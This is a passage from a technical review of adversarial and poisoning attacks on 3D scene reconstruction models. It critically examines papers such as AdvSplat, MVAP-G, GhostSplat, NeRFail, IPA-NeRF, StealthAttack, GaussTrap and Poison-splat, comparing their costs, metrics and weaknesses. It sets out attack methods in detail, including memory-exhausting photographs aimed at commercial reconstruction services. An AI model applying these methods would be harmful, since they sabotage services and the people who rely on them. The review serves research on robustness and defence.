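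$$F = C B C^{\top}, \qquad C_{k,i} = \gamma(k)\cos\left(\frac{\pi}{8}\left(i+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)k\right)$$

where i counts pixels along one side of the block, k counts frequencies from 0 to 7, and γ(k) is a scaling factor. The random patterns change only the 3 by 3 corner of F that holds the coarsest waves. That leaves 9 numbers out of every 64, or 55,296 for the two photographs, and 40 directions now capture about 0.07 per cent of what remains of the gradient. The restriction pays off only if the model is sensitive to coarse changes. Qiao and colleagues expected that it would be, because low frequencies carry most of the structure in an image.

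Even so, each estimate is mostly noise, so the attack needs a great many steps. At each step, the software converts the estimated gradient back into pixels and makes an ordinary PGD update, which moves each pixel value up or down by 2/255 according to the gradient's sign. Taking the sign turns the smooth waves into patches with hard edges, so the finished perturbation contains fine detail even though the search is restricted to low frequencies.

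### Searching without a gradient

Gradient estimates can fail if small probes barely change the model's output, or if the error changes abruptly rather than smoothly. For such cases, Qiao and colleagues built a second variant around CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a standard method for optimising a function using only its values.

CMA-ES keeps a Gaussian distribution over perturbations, again in the coarse DCT coefficients. In each round it draws 40 candidates, clips each to the budget, runs the model on each, and ranks them by how bad the resulting renders are. The 20 most harmful candidates then determine the centre of the distribution for the next round. Their weights fall with rank, so the top candidate contributes about 17 per cent of the new centre and the twentieth almost nothing.

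The "covariance adaptation" in the name is a further step that widens the distribution in directions that have proved useful. A full covariance matrix over 55,296 coefficients would have about three billion entries, so Qiao and colleagues keep one spread per coefficient. For photographs of this size, their algorithm's learning rates are so small that these spreads would change by less than 0.01% in 10,000 rounds. In practice, the method is close to a plain random search with a moving centre and an adjustable step size. It needs one model run per candidate instead of two per pattern, and its perturbation stays mostly coarse because it does not use a sign function.

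### The damage to three models

Qiao and colleagues attacked three published models, DepthSplat, NoPoSplat and AnySplat, on scenes from the RE10K and DL3DV datasets. Only DepthSplat needs camera positions as input. Each model received two source views, both altered with ε = 8/255. The table gives average LPIPS on RE10K, where higher values mean worse renders. The white-box column gives results for a PGD attack that used the true gradient and ran for only 50 steps.

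| Model | Clean | Query attack, estimated gradient | Query attack, evolutionary | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 0.228 | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| NoPoSplat | 0.165 | 0.417 | 0.549 | 0.692 |
| AnySplat | 0.271 | 0.588 | 0.561 | 0.658 |

By this measure, not having the weights weakens the attack surprisingly little. The better of the two query variants produced 96 per cent of the white-box rise in LPIPS on DepthSplat, 82 per cent on AnySplat and 73 per cent on NoPoSplat. The attack also worked on DL3DV, where LPIPS rose from 0.173 to as much as 0.439 for NoPoSplat and from 0.285 to 0.502 for AnySplat. These are the best results so far for an attacker who can only query a neural rendering model.

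The estimated-gradient attack did more harm than the evolutionary search on two of the models but less on NoPoSplat. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to NoPoSplat's training on a mixture of two datasets, which they say gives it a larger capacity and makes its gradients harder to estimate. This explanation is incomplete, because a mixed training set does not make a network larger. But the white-box attack raised LPIPS more on NoPoSplat than on either of the other models, which suggests that the estimated-gradient attack was weaker there because the estimate was poor, rather than because the model is unusually robust.

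The attack is optimised only on renders from the source positions, but the example images show that it also ruined renders from three new viewpoints in each scene. With NeRFool, a perturbation computed for one view had almost no effect on the others. The difference is probably because a feed-forward 3DGS model produces a single set of Gaussians and draws every view from it, whereas a generalizable NeRF combines features afresh for each ray. Qiao and colleagues found large changes in the colours and opacities of the Gaussians, which would be visible from most directions.

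The two models that work out camera positions themselves can also score low because an altered photograph shifts the whole coordinate system, so that the software renders the scene from the wrong place. The image then matches the true photograph poorly even if it looks fine. Qiao and colleagues noticed such shifts in their white-box tests. The shifts may explain why AnySplat's PSNR on DL3DV fell from 19.34 to 14.43 dB while its DINO similarity, which compares the content of two images through the features of a pretrained network, fell only from 0.923 to 0.849. A user who can move the camera would barely notice a shifted origin, but it might cause problems for a robot that relies on the positions.

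Qiao and colleagues repeated the query attacks on DepthSplat with four values of the budget ε, using one scene from each collection. The table gives the PSNR in decibels.

| ε | RE10K scene, estimated gradient | RE10K scene, evolutionary | DL3DV scene, estimated gradient | DL3DV scene, evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 23.65 | 23.59 | 15.61 | 20.23 |
| 4/255 | 5.96 | 9.91 | 9.71 | 14.08 |
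| 8/255 | 4.38 | 8.39 | 8.09 | 10.82 |
| 16/255 | 7.20 | 7.54 | 8.01 | 9.49 |

On the RE10K scene, the model's render was usable at a perturbation budget of ε = 2/255 but useless at 4/255, and larger budgets did little further damage. The step size may have contributed to this apparent threshold. If the attack kept its usual step of 2/255, then at ε = 2/255 one noisy step was as large as the whole budget, so the perturbation could not build up gradually and a smaller step might have done more damage.

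The scores are also inconsistent with each other. With the evolutionary search at 8/255, the RE10K render scored a very low 8.39 dB, but its DINO similarity to the true image was 0.908, higher than the 0.802 at 4/255. A large shift in brightness or colour would produce that combination, because it changes every pixel but leaves the content recognisable. One scene per collection is too few to show how typical these results are.

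### 800,000 model runs per scene

Qiao and colleagues describe both attacks as query-efficient. The gradient variant runs for 10,000 steps with 40 pairs of probes per step, so it needs 800,000 model runs per scene. If each run takes one second and they run one after another, that is a little over nine days. The evolutionary variant needs 400,000 runs, which would take between four and five days at the same rate. Each search produces one altered pair of photographs, and the attacker has to repeat it for every new scene.

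The number of requests may be a bigger obstacle than time. The 80 probes within a step do not depend on one another, so an attacker who could send them all at once would finish the 10,000 steps in under three hours. The attack would still require 800,000 requests. At one cent per reconstruction, a single scene would cost $8,000, and with a limit of 1,000 requests a day, the attack would take more than two years. The operator would also see hundreds of thousands of near-identical pairs of photographs from one customer, or from a group of accounts that all submit the same room.

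The efficiency claim has a narrower basis. Qiao and colleagues ran both variants with and without the DCT restriction, using the same number of samples, and the restricted versions reached a higher error. This supports the restriction as an improvement, but it doesn't show that the attack needs few queries in absolute terms. They don't report how many queries it takes to reach a set level of damage, and ten thousand steps may be far more than necessary. They also don't compare AdvSplat with any other query attack. They argue that simpler methods based on random search can't work here because these models have no decision boundary to explore and large networks hardly react to random noise. The lack of a decision boundary rules out attacks that need a classifier's label, but a random search can use the reconstruction error just as AdvSplat does, so an experiment would have been worthwhile.

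Qiao and colleagues also simulated the black box by running published models on their own server without using the gradients. A real attacker whose victim runs DepthSplat would download the weights and use the white-box attack, which takes 50 steps. Query attacks make sense only against a private model, and the study tested no private models or commercial services.

A service would probably add steps that the experiments leave out. Image files usually store whole brightness levels, so if the probes are small, rounding erases part of them before they reach the model. If the service returns compressed images, compression errors may hide the small differences in error on which the estimate depends. The finished photographs must then still work after the victim's software has processed them. JPEG compression works on 8 by 8 blocks with the same transform and usually preserves coarse waves best,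 which might favour the evolutionary variant, whose perturbation is mostly coarse. Resizing or cropping would move the block boundaries. Qiao and colleagues tested none of this, so nobody yet knows how much of the damage would remain.

A service that lets users download the finished 3DGS scene gives an attacker more access than AdvSplat requires, because the attacker could render the scene locally from any position, with no rounding of the output. The access that the attack assumes is therefore plausible, and the number of requests is the harder condition to meet.

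### Attacking one model with the gradients of another

A transfer attack uses no queries. Qiao and colleagues tested it by computing white-box perturbations on each of their three models and giving the altered photographs to the other two. The table shows averages on RE10K, with a range where the two surrogates gave different results.

| Victim | PSNR, clean | PSNR, transfer | PSNR, white-box | LPIPS, clean | LPIPS, transfer |
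|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 21.09 | 20.10–20.32 | 6.82 | 0.228 | 0.294–0.406 |
| NoPoSplat | 22.50 | 22.02–22.36 | 8.82 | 0.165 | 0.265–0.310 |
| AnySplat | 18.94 | 17.86–18.15 | 10.20 | 0.271 | 0.440–0.454 |

The transferred attack barely works when measured by PSNR. DepthSplat lost at most about one decibel, compared with more than 14 under the white-box attack. The effect looks much larger in LPIPS. Perturbations made using NoPoSplat raised DepthSplat's score from 0.228 to 0.406, nearly half of the white-box rise, and AnySplat was affected about as much in proportion when it was the victim. Perturbations made using AnySplat lowered DepthSplat's PSNR more than NoPoSplat's did but raised its LPIPS less, so which surrogate is better depends on the metric.

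Part of this damage may be noise from the source photographs, which even a perfect model would reproduce, rather than failed reconstruction. If the full 8/255 perturbation showed through in the render and was unrelated to the errors already there, it would lower DepthSplat's PSNR from 21.09 dB to about 20.6 and NoPoSplat's from 22.50 to about 21.8. DepthSplat's transfer scores are a little below 20.6, while NoPoSplat's are above 21.8, so visible noise could account for NoPoSplat's entire loss in PSNR. LPIPS is very sensitive to fine texture, which may explain why it rose so much more. A control with random noise of the same strength would separate the two effects, but Qiao and colleagues do not report one.

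They conclude that transfer attacks are "infeasible" against feed-forward 3DGS models. They attribute this to the models building on different pretrained networks with different training data, so that a change that disturbs the features of one leaves the features of another mostly intact. This is a reasonable explanation of the numbers, and it matches the example images, which show little visible damage. But the experiment covers only the simplest form of the attack, 50 steps of PGD on a single surrogate, with no technique to help the perturbation generalize. Researchers who want transfer usually compute the perturbation on several surrogates at once, apply random resizing and shifts during the attack, or target internal features instead of the final output.

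The test favoured the attacker in one respect by excluding a mismatch in image processing that an outsider attacking an unknown service always faces. Qiao and colleagues left out DL3DV because the three models resize and crop its photographs differently, which would have made the comparison unfair.

### When transfer works better

Work on other kinds of model suggests that how well an attack transfers depends a good deal on the method and on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, computed perturbations on one image classifier, a transformer called CaiT-S, and tried them on others. The attack succeeded 79.4 per cent of the time on ViT-B, another transformer, but only 49.7 per cent on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which targets models that answer questions about images, concentrates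 the perturbation on the regions that the text refers to. Its perturbations matched the regions that an image encoder relies on much more closely than those of an earlier attack, with a rank correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.05.

Neither result carries over directly, because a classifier fails as soon as one wrong label scores higher than the right one, which may take only a small perturbation. A reconstruction has to be wrong over most of the image to count as ruined, so the same degree of shared weakness would do less harm to a reconstruction model.

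A closer test comes from Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *PoInit-of-View*. Their targets are per-scene systems, but the lesson about transfer is general. Most such systems start with structure-from-motion, the procedure by which COLMAP finds distinctive points in each photograph, matches them between photographs, and works out where the cameras stood. An attack on this step should harm whatever runs after it. COLMAP isn't differentiable, so Wang and colleagues used a 3DGS model as the surrogate. They chose an objective that makes the edges in an altered photograph disagree with the edges in an unaltered one:

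$$\mathcal{L}_{CVI} = \left\lVert G(R) - G(A) \right\rVert_1$$

In this formula, R is the clean reference view, A is the altered view, and G computes how sharply brightness changes at each pixel. COLMAP identifies a point by the pattern of edges around it. If that pattern differs between photographs, COLMAP can't match the point, and with too few matches it can't place the camera.

The attack perturbed 60 per cent of the photographs, with ε = 16/255. On the 15 Tanks and Temples scenes, COLMAP could place the cameras of only 24.3 per cent of the photographs, down from 93.5 per cent. The average PSNR fell from 21.62 to 16.24 dB for Instant-NGP, a fast NeRF, and from 23.93 to 17.63 dB for Mip-Splatting, a variant of 3DGS. The squared error therefore rose by a factor of about 3.5 for Instant-NGP and a little over 4 for Mip-Splatting. Wang and colleagues describe the PSNR losses as roughly 25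 per cent, but percentages mean little here because PSNR is logarithmic.

Wang and colleagues also tried a conventional attack, which pushes each render away from the correct image, as NeRFool does. Mip-Splatting scored 23.53 dB under this attack and 23.43 dB under random noise, so the attack transferred no better than noise. An objective aimed at a shared component lowered the score by more than 6 dB. Someone who had tried only the conventional attack could have concluded that transfer was "infeasible" here too.

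The evidence for transfer is limited because all three systems in the study took their camera positions from COLMAP. The attack crossed from one renderer to another but was not tested with other structure-from-motion programs, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work. The size of the perturbation is also uncertain. They report an average PSNR of 27.8 dB between clean and altered photographs on five scenes, but 22.3 dB in a later comparison of objectives. With ε = 16/255 the lowest possible value is 24.0 dB, so either some photographs exceeded the perturbation budget or the second figure measures something else.

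NoPoSplat and AnySplat don't use COLMAP, so the attack has no obvious way to affect them. But feed-forward models may share pretrained components, because developers often start from the same few networks. *VEAttack* (2025) exploits this kind of sharing in vision-language models. The attacker uses only the public image encoder, without access to the rest of the model or to its task, and changes the image until the encoder's features no longer resemble the original ones. This is a grey-box setting, since the attacker has to know which encoder the victim uses. The developers of a reconstruction service may have named their encoder in a technical report. Nobody has yet published such an attack on feed-forward 3DGS. The current evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Qiao and colleagues make: simple transfer between these three models fails, and better methods remain untried.

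### MVAP-G: one generator for many scenes

AdvSplat and NeRFool compute a new perturbation for every scene. In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (August 2026), Song, Luo and colleagues instead train a generator network, MVAP-G, once. It takes any set of photographs and returns a perturbation for each in a single pass. The attack targets VGGT, specifically the 3D point cloud it produces.

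During training, the generator alters a batch of photographs, VGGT reconstructs the scene, and the software computes the average distance of the reconstructed points from the origin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \frac{1}{|\hat{P}|}\sum_{p\in\hat{P}} \lVert p \rVert_2$$

Here P̂ is the cloud of points that VGGT produces from the altered photographs. Training adjusts the generator's weights to reduce this distance, so that the scene collapses towards a single point. The gradient has to pass through VGGT to reach the generator, so the attacker needs VGGT's weights throughout training. A second term penalises visible changes to the photographs.

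The generator also compares the photographs with one another, because VGGT combines evidence from all views and can partly repair the damage if the perturbations do not agree. Song and colleagues found that without this comparison, 32 altered views still gave a fragmented but recognisable shape. Although training targeted only the points, the generator's perturbations also spoiled VGGT's depth maps and camera positions, because all three outputs depend on the same internal features.

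Song and colleagues measure the damage as Chamfer distance, the average distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, taken in both directions. Higher values mean that the attacked cloud is further from the clean one. The numbers of views are in brackets.

| Perturbation | COCO (1) | LLFF (8) | LLFF (25) | CO3D (8) | CO3D (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.534 | 0.941 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.672 |
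| One fixed pattern for all scenes | 0.565 | 0.980 | 1.043 | 0.671 | 0.659 |
| PGD, 20 steps per scene | 1.535 | 1.817 | 1.925 | 1.958 | 2.00 |
| MVAP-G, one pass | 1.566 | 1.857 | 1.910 | 2.011 | 2.047 |

A single pass of the generator did about as much damage as 20 steps of PGD computed for the same scene. Song and colleagues write that MVAP-G had the highest distance in every configuration, but PGD's was slightly higher with 25 views on LLFF. Differences this small matter little. Once a cloud has collapsed to a point, its distance from the clean cloud can't grow much further, so both attacks are probably near the maximum.

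An attack with this objective could raise the Chamfer distance just by shrinking the point cloud, unless the software first brings both clouds to the same scale. A reconstruction from photographs alone has no natural scale, so a cloud with the right shape at half the size is as useful as the original. The surprisingly high distances for random noise, up to half of those for the attack on LLFF, may have a similar cause. The published images do show broken geometry and not just a smaller copy, but a distance computed after rescaling would better measure how much of the shape survives.

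The perturbations are about as strong as those in AdvSplat. The main paper gives no number for ε, but the altered photographs had an average PSNR of 29.8 dB against the originals. With a limit of 8/255 the PSNR cannot fall below 30.1 dB, so the limit must have been somewhat higher.

Training took about 20 days on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090. It used ordinary single photographs for the first four million iterations, then sets of two to ten views from seven 3D collections. The trained generator processes a new scene in 50 to 500 milliseconds, depending on the number of views, compared with 25 to 200 seconds for PGD. At 200 seconds per scene, an attacker could run PGD on more than 8,000 scenes in 20 days, so the generator helps only an attacker who wants to alter photographs on a very large scale, or so quickly that there is no time to optimise. One example would be malicious software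 between a robot's camera and its mapping system.

The fixed pattern, by contrast, beat random noise by a few hundredths at most on the datasets in the table, and it was slightly worse than noise on CO3D with 25 views. Song and colleagues argue that a static pattern can't adapt to the varied geometry of different scenes. They tried only one method of computing such a pattern, published in 2017, and later methods might do better. A fixed pattern that worked would be far more convenient for an attacker than a generator, since anyone could add it to any photograph with ordinary editing software.

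An attacker who can tamper with the model can use one fixed pattern across scenes by training the model to respond to it. *GhostSplat* (2026) describes a backdoor, a hidden rule that the attacker trains into the weights of a feed-forward 3DGS model before releasing them for download. The model works normally unless the input photographs contain a certain faint pattern. It then adds the attacker's chosen content to the scene in a consistent 3D position, even for scenes not used in training. *GhostSplat* reports success with three architectures, including DepthSplat. The attack requires control over the victim's supply of software, not just over some photographs.

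MVAP-G does not change VGGT's weights, but it needs them to compute gradients during training. Song and colleagues call the perturbations transferable, which in their experiments means that they work on new scenes. Every test attacked the same VGGT that had supplied the gradients, so by the definitions used here MVAP-G is a white-box attack that does its heavy computation in advance. The attacker then needs neither gradients nor queries to use it, which makes it a practical threat to anyone who runs the public version of VGGT unchanged. The experiments do not show whether it works on a model that the attacker has never seen. AnySplat would be a good first test because it is built on VGGT. Running it on photographs altered by MVAP-G would take minutes and would show whether a shared pretrained network is enough for an attack to transfer from one reconstruction model to another.

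## Poisoned photographs: attacks on models fitted to a single scene

Someone attacking a per-scene model has no fitted model to query or copy, so they have to alter the photographs before the victim starts the fit. The alterations have to still work after tens of thousands of fitting steps on a machine the attacker can't see.

Researchers write this as a two-level optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\tilde V}\ A(G^{*}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad G^{*} = \arg\min_{G}\ \mathcal{L}(G,\tilde V), \qquad \lVert \tilde V_k - V_k\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

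Here V_k is an original photograph, Ṽ_k is the altered version, G is a scene model, 𝓛 is the ordinary fitting error, and A measures whatever the attacker wants to increase. The attacker searches for the altered photographs that make A largest when the victim fits the best-matching scene model, G*, to them.

Nobody solves this problem exactly. To test one set of photographs, the attacker has to run a complete fit. *Poison-splat* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an attack that increases the memory and time 3DGS needs, reports a fitting time of 25 minutes for one indoor scene. Five hundred such trials would take almost nine days. A gradient would save many trials, but the attacker would have to compute it through the whole fit, and the steps at which 3DGS clones or deletes a blob have no gradient. Attackers therefore fit a stand-in model on their own computer, alternating between a few steps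 towards their own aim and a few steps that imitate the victim's fitting.

No attacker here starts with the victim's weights, so every attack that works purely through photographs is black-box towards the reconstruction model. The label therefore does little to distinguish these attacks. A more useful distinction is whether the victim ran the software that the attacker had prepared for. Lu and colleagues make this distinction, calling their attack white-box if the attacker knows the victim's system in detail and black-box if not.

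Wu, Feng and Huang (2023) developed the first poisoning attack on NeRF that they knew of, to stop strangers from reconstructing private scenes. In *Shielding the Unseen*, they shifted pixels slightly within each photograph so that a NeRF fitted to the result would fail. Later attackers had more specific aims than a failed reconstruction.

### How honest photographs outvote altered ones

A poisoned photograph competes with every other photograph of the same spot. Suppose n photographs show a matt point of true colour c, and the attacker changes that point by δ_i in photograph i. If the fit minimises squared error and gives the point a single colour, the best choice is the average:

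$$c^{*} = c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

If five of 100 photographs are brighter by 32 levels out of 255, averaging them all shifts the point by only 1.6 levels. If the attacker changes all 100 by 32 levels in random directions, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 3.2 levels. The shift reaches 32 levels only if all 100 changes are in the same direction. The loss in 3DGS relies mainly on absolute error, which the median minimises, and altering five photographs out of 100 would barely move the median.

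This protection has three gaps. First, if altered photographs agree with one another, the model fits them as it would real ones. Second, both NeRF and 3DGS let colour vary with viewing direction, so a model can fit one odd photograph by giving a surface an odd colour from that angle alone. Third, a camera may see regions that no other camera covers, so no other photograph can contradict a false object there. Each attack below uses at least one of these gaps.

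### NeRFail: perturbations that survive refitting

In *NeRFail*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) aimed to make a classifier mislabel images rendered from a poisoned NeRF. They attached the perturbation to the object's surface so that it would be consistent across all the photographs.

The attacker first fits a NeRF to the clean photographs. For each pixel in three chosen views, the software finds the point along the ray that contributes most to the pixel. These points form a cloud of surface points, each with an adjustable colour change. To perturb a photograph from any other position, the software locates the surface point behind each pixel and takes a weighted average of the changes stored at its nearest neighbours in the cloud, giving closer neighbours more weight. The attacker then adjusts the stored changes using the classifier's gradients. A simple version, NeRFail-S, takes sign-of-gradient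 steps as PGD does. The full version looks for the smallest change that pushes each view over the classifier's nearest decision boundary.

The important test is fitting a new NeRF to the perturbed training photographs. The table gives the classifier's error rate, first on the images the attacker altered directly (200 per object) and then on renders of the refitted NeRF from new viewpoints (100 per object). The first two rows are standard attacks that ignore 3D structure.

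| Attack | Inception v3, altered images | Inception v3, new renders | ViT-B/16, altered images | ViT-B/16, new renders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate perturbation per image | 59.3% | 0.8% | 99.9% | 2.4% |
| One pattern for all images | 46.8% | 2.5% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| NeRFail | 66.0% | 42.4% | 98.9% | 77.9% |
| NeRFail-S | 72.6% | 61.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Refitting removed almost all of the two ordinary attacks, as expected from the averaging argument. Even the single fixed pattern failed, because it stays in the same place in every image and so falls on a different part of the object each time the camera moves.

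NeRFail has to change the photographs a lot to work, though. It fooled the Inception v3 classifier on 2 per cent of the new renders at ε = 8/255, 52 per cent at 16/255 and 92 per cent at 32/255. A photograph altered by the full 32 levels has a peak signal-to-noise ratio of only about 18 dB, so the change would be easy to see. The success rate also varied between objects, from 16 per cent for a ship to 99 per cent for a microphone.

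The attacker in this test has the classifier's weights, the photographs of the object and their camera positions. Jiang and colleagues trained the classifiers themselves, and the task was to tell eight computer-generated objects apart, which is much easier than what a deployed detector faces. The second NeRF was newly fitted, but with the same original NeRF software that the attacker had used to build the surface points. The main paper therefore shows that the perturbation survives a second fit, but not whether it survives a fit with different software.

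### IPA-NeRF: a false image from one viewpoint

Later in 2024, the same group tried to plant a picture visible only from one chosen position, which *IPA-NeRF* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the backdoor view. The scene should look normal from everywhere else.

Their algorithm runs inside an ordinary NeRF fit of 200,000 steps, which it divides into 1,000 rounds. Each round goes as follows:

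1. The software copies the current model and trains the copy for 10 steps to show the false picture from the backdoor view. It also penalises changes at viewpoints 13 and 15 degrees away.
2. It renders the training views from the copy and clips each pixel to within ε = 32/255 of the clean photograph. These renders become the new training photographs.
3. The main model trains on them for 200 steps. The backdoor view itself is left out, so no honest photograph contradicts the false picture there.

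On eight synthetic objects, the render at the backdoor view matched a picture of the Earth with an average PSNR of 25.1 dB, and a picture of a starry sky with 19.3 dB. PSNR on the other test views fell from 29.8 dB for a clean NeRF to 26.9 and 26.1 dB, respectively. Views 13 and 15 degrees from the backdoor were degraded more, with a PSNR of 22.4 dB for the Earth picture, measured against a clean model's renders.

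Jiang and colleagues write that they achieve this by adding small perturbations "solely to the training set". However, the photographs change 1,000 times while the main model is training, each time in response to the model's current state, and the reported scores come from that model. A real attacker would hand over one fixed set of photographs and have no further access to the training. The paper's main text reports no test that fits a fresh model to the final photographs, although NeRFail passed a test of this kind. Without one, we can't tell how much of the false picture a real victim would see.

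The group also attacked two faster NeRF programs, Instant-NGP and Nerfacto, and used Instant-NGP to turn a "no passing" sign into a "no parking" sign in a real road scene. Each attack ran inside the program it targeted. The method can therefore be adapted to other software if the attacker knows which program to target.

### StealthAttack: a false object where no other camera looks

By 2025, researchers had turned to 3DGS, where the method behind IPA-NeRF did not work. *StealthAttack* (Ke, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to 3DGS and tested it on the Mip-NeRF 360 scenes. The view from the chosen position matched the intended false object with a PSNR of 13.23 dB, compared with 13.21 dB for an unattacked model. Replacing the photograph at that position with one that had the object pasted in did no better (13.22 dB), because the other photographs outweighed it.

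Ke and colleagues got around this by placing the object in the scene directly. 3DGS does not start from nothing. It starts from a sparse cloud of points, normally the ones that COLMAP recovers along with the camera positions. The attacker first fits a clean scene, divides it into small cells, and estimates how much matter there is around any location x:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} K_h\big(x - c(s)\big)\,\rho(s)$$

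where S is the set of cells, c(s) is the centre of cell s, ρ(s) is the total opacity of the Gaussians in it, and K_h is a bell-shaped weight that falls off with distance. For each pixel of the false object, the software follows the ray from the chosen camera and finds the emptiest spot in front of the real scenery. It adds a point of the right colour there. Empty spots tend to lie outside the view of the other cameras or behind something that hides them, so few photographs contradict the new points.

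A final component adds random noise to all the other photographs during training. The noise starts strong and fades to nothing, which weakens the agreement between those photographs while the scene is taking shape and lets their views recover later. The table shows what each component contributed. A scene counts as a success if the false object scores above 25 dB and the other views lose at most 3 dB.

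| Components | False object, PSNR | Other views, PSNR | Successful scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped photograph only | 13.22 | 29.46 | 0 of 7 |
| Swapped photograph and noise | 13.31 | 27.79 | 0 of 7 |
| Swapped photograph and added points | 26.01 | 29.40 | 6 of 7 |
| All three | 27.04 | 27.76 | 7 of 7 |

Nearly all the effect comes from the added points, which are not photographs. Ke and colleagues say that their approach "resembles black-box attacks", and the attacker indeed needs no gradients from the victim's model. But the attacker has to replace the starting point cloud. To add the noise, the attacker must also change the training procedure, because the noise's strength depends on the current training step. A victim who downloads a ready-made package of photographs, camera positions and points could receive the poisoned cloud without noticing. A service that accepts only photographs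 and runs COLMAP itself would discard the poisoned cloud, so the attacker would have only the swapped photograph, which had a success rate of zero.

The experiments also measured how coverage by other cameras protects a scene. On a dataset with irregular camera paths, Ke and colleagues attacked three viewpoints, with the least, median and most coverage, and the false object scored 29.9, 26.7 and 17.5 dB respectively. The average on a third dataset, Tanks and Temples, was 21.3 dB, below the paper's own 25 dB threshold for success. People can therefore protect a capture by photographing the important parts from many overlapping positions. Ke and colleagues tested their attack only on 3DGS.

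### GaussTrap: when the attacker does the fitting

*GaussTrap* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the same aim as IPA-NeRF and describes its method as a poisoning framework. However, its attacker runs the entire fit and then publishes the finished scene for others to download. The victim never sees the photographs. This makes the attack closer to ComplicitSplat, which tampers with scene files, than to anything an outsider could do by uploading pictures.

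The attack repeats a three-stage cycle 2,500 times. It trains the scene for 25 steps to show the false picture from the chosen viewpoint, then for five steps to make nearby viewpoints match renders of a clean model, and then for five steps on the ordinary photographs. The first stage produces large errors, and because the density control of 3DGS adds Gaussians wherever the fit is poor, it fills the space in front of that camera with tiny ones. The attacker also raises the cutoff for adding Gaussians to step 100,000, so the software can keep adding them throughout the 87,500-step attack.

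On Mip-NeRF 360, GaussTrap's false picture scored 37.7 dB and StealthAttack's scored 30.6 dB in the same tests, while the ordinary test views were about equally good (26.0 and 25.7 dB). GaussTrap's attacker has complete control over the fit, which explains at least part of that lead, so the comparison doesn't show that GaussTrap is the better choice for an attacker without this control.

Hong and colleagues also tried to remove the false picture by training the poisoned scene for another 1,000 steps on clean photographs. The picture remained, and the quality of the test views of the synthetic objects fell from 28.0 to 25.5 dB. The people at risk are those who have only the download, because a victim with clean photographs could discard it and fit a new scene. Fitting a scene took Lu and colleagues under ten minutes for objects from the same collection.

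### Poison-splat: photographs that exhaust the server

Poison-splat (Lu et al., ICLR 2025) alters photographs so that 3DGS creates far more blobs than the scene needs, which slows the victim's computer or makes it run out of memory.

The attacker would like to maximise the number of Gaussians, but that number has no gradient. Lu and colleagues found that it rises with the total variation of the images, a measure of how sharply neighbouring pixels differ:

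$$S_{TV}(V) = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{\left|V^{i+1,j}-V^{i,j}\right|^2+\left|V^{i,j+1}-V^{i,j}\right|^2}$$

A blank wall adds nothing to this sum. If an attacker overlays a fine checkerboard that makes alternate pixels 16 levels lighter and 16 levels darker, each pixel differs from its neighbours by 32 levels and adds about 45 to it, although the wall still looks fairly plain from a distance.

Roughening each photograph separately worked much less well, because the false textures differed between photographs and 3DGS could not reproduce them in 3D. The full attack starts by fitting a stand-in 3DGS scene to the clean photographs. It then picks a view at random, renders it from the stand-in, increases the render's total variation, and clips the result to within ε of the clean photograph. It fits the stand-in to this image for one step, then moves on to another view. Because each new image starts as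 a render of the same 3D scene, the roughness gradually becomes a texture that is consistent across the photographs.

The table shows four of the scenes that Lu and colleagues attacked, with peak memory in gigabytes and fitting time in minutes.

| Scene | Memory, clean | Memory, ε = 16/255 | Memory, no limit | Time, clean | Time, ε = 16/255 | Time, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotdog (synthetic) | 3.3 | 29.7 | 47.9 | 8.6 | 17.4 | 38.9 |
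| Room | 12.3 | 46.2 | 57.5 | 25.4 | 48.0 | 76.3 |
| Bicycle | 17.7 | 27.1 | 63.2 | 33.4 | 44.4 | 81.5 |
| Courthouse | 11.4 | 12.7 | 29.9 | 13.8 | 14.5 | 25.3 |

When changes to the photographs were limited to ε = 16/255, five of the twelve scenes listed in the main paper needed more than 24 gigabytes of memory, the capacity of many common graphics cards. All twelve needed more than that when the changes had no limit.

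Lu and colleagues altered every photograph in the set. Assuming that much access would be demanding in most poisoning scenarios, but here the victim is the company that does the fitting, and the attacker can be a customer. Companies such as Polycam and KIRI accept whole sets of pictures from their customers. Such an attacker has little need to hide the changes, so the columns without a limit matter more than they would in other attacks. The experiments assume that the camera positions arrive with the photographs and stay correct. Lu and colleagues did not attack a commercial service, and one that estimates the positions from altered photographs might get a different result.

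Lu and colleagues also tested the attack on different software, which no other paper in this section does in its main text. They ran Scaffold-GS, a variant that organises its Gaussians around anchor points, on photographs prepared for standard 3DGS. At ε = 16/255, the number of Gaussians increased two- to fivefold on the four scenes listed, but memory use rose by only 21 to 60 per cent and fitting time by 7 to 88 per cent. Memory use peaked at 12.2 gigabytes, or 22.1 when changes to the photographs were unlimited. Lu and colleagues conclude that the attack generalises robustly. The photographs did produce extra Gaussians in Scaffold-GS, but on these scenes the software would not have run out of memory on a 24-gigabyte card.

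A provider might cap the number of Gaussians. Lu and colleagues show that a cap blurs the attacked scenes, because the software can't distinguish false texture from real detail. Their figures also suggest that a cap wouldn't reliably limit memory use. The attacked hotdog scene used 29.7 gigabytes with 1.1 million Gaussians, while the clean bicycle scene used 17.7 gigabytes with 5.8 million, so a cap high enough for the bicycle would not have stopped the attack on the hotdog. A limit on memory and time per job would stop both attacks. A malicious customer would then ruin only their own reconstruction, but someone who secretly altered another customer's photographs could still ruin that customer's job.

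### DefenseSplat: filtering the photographs first

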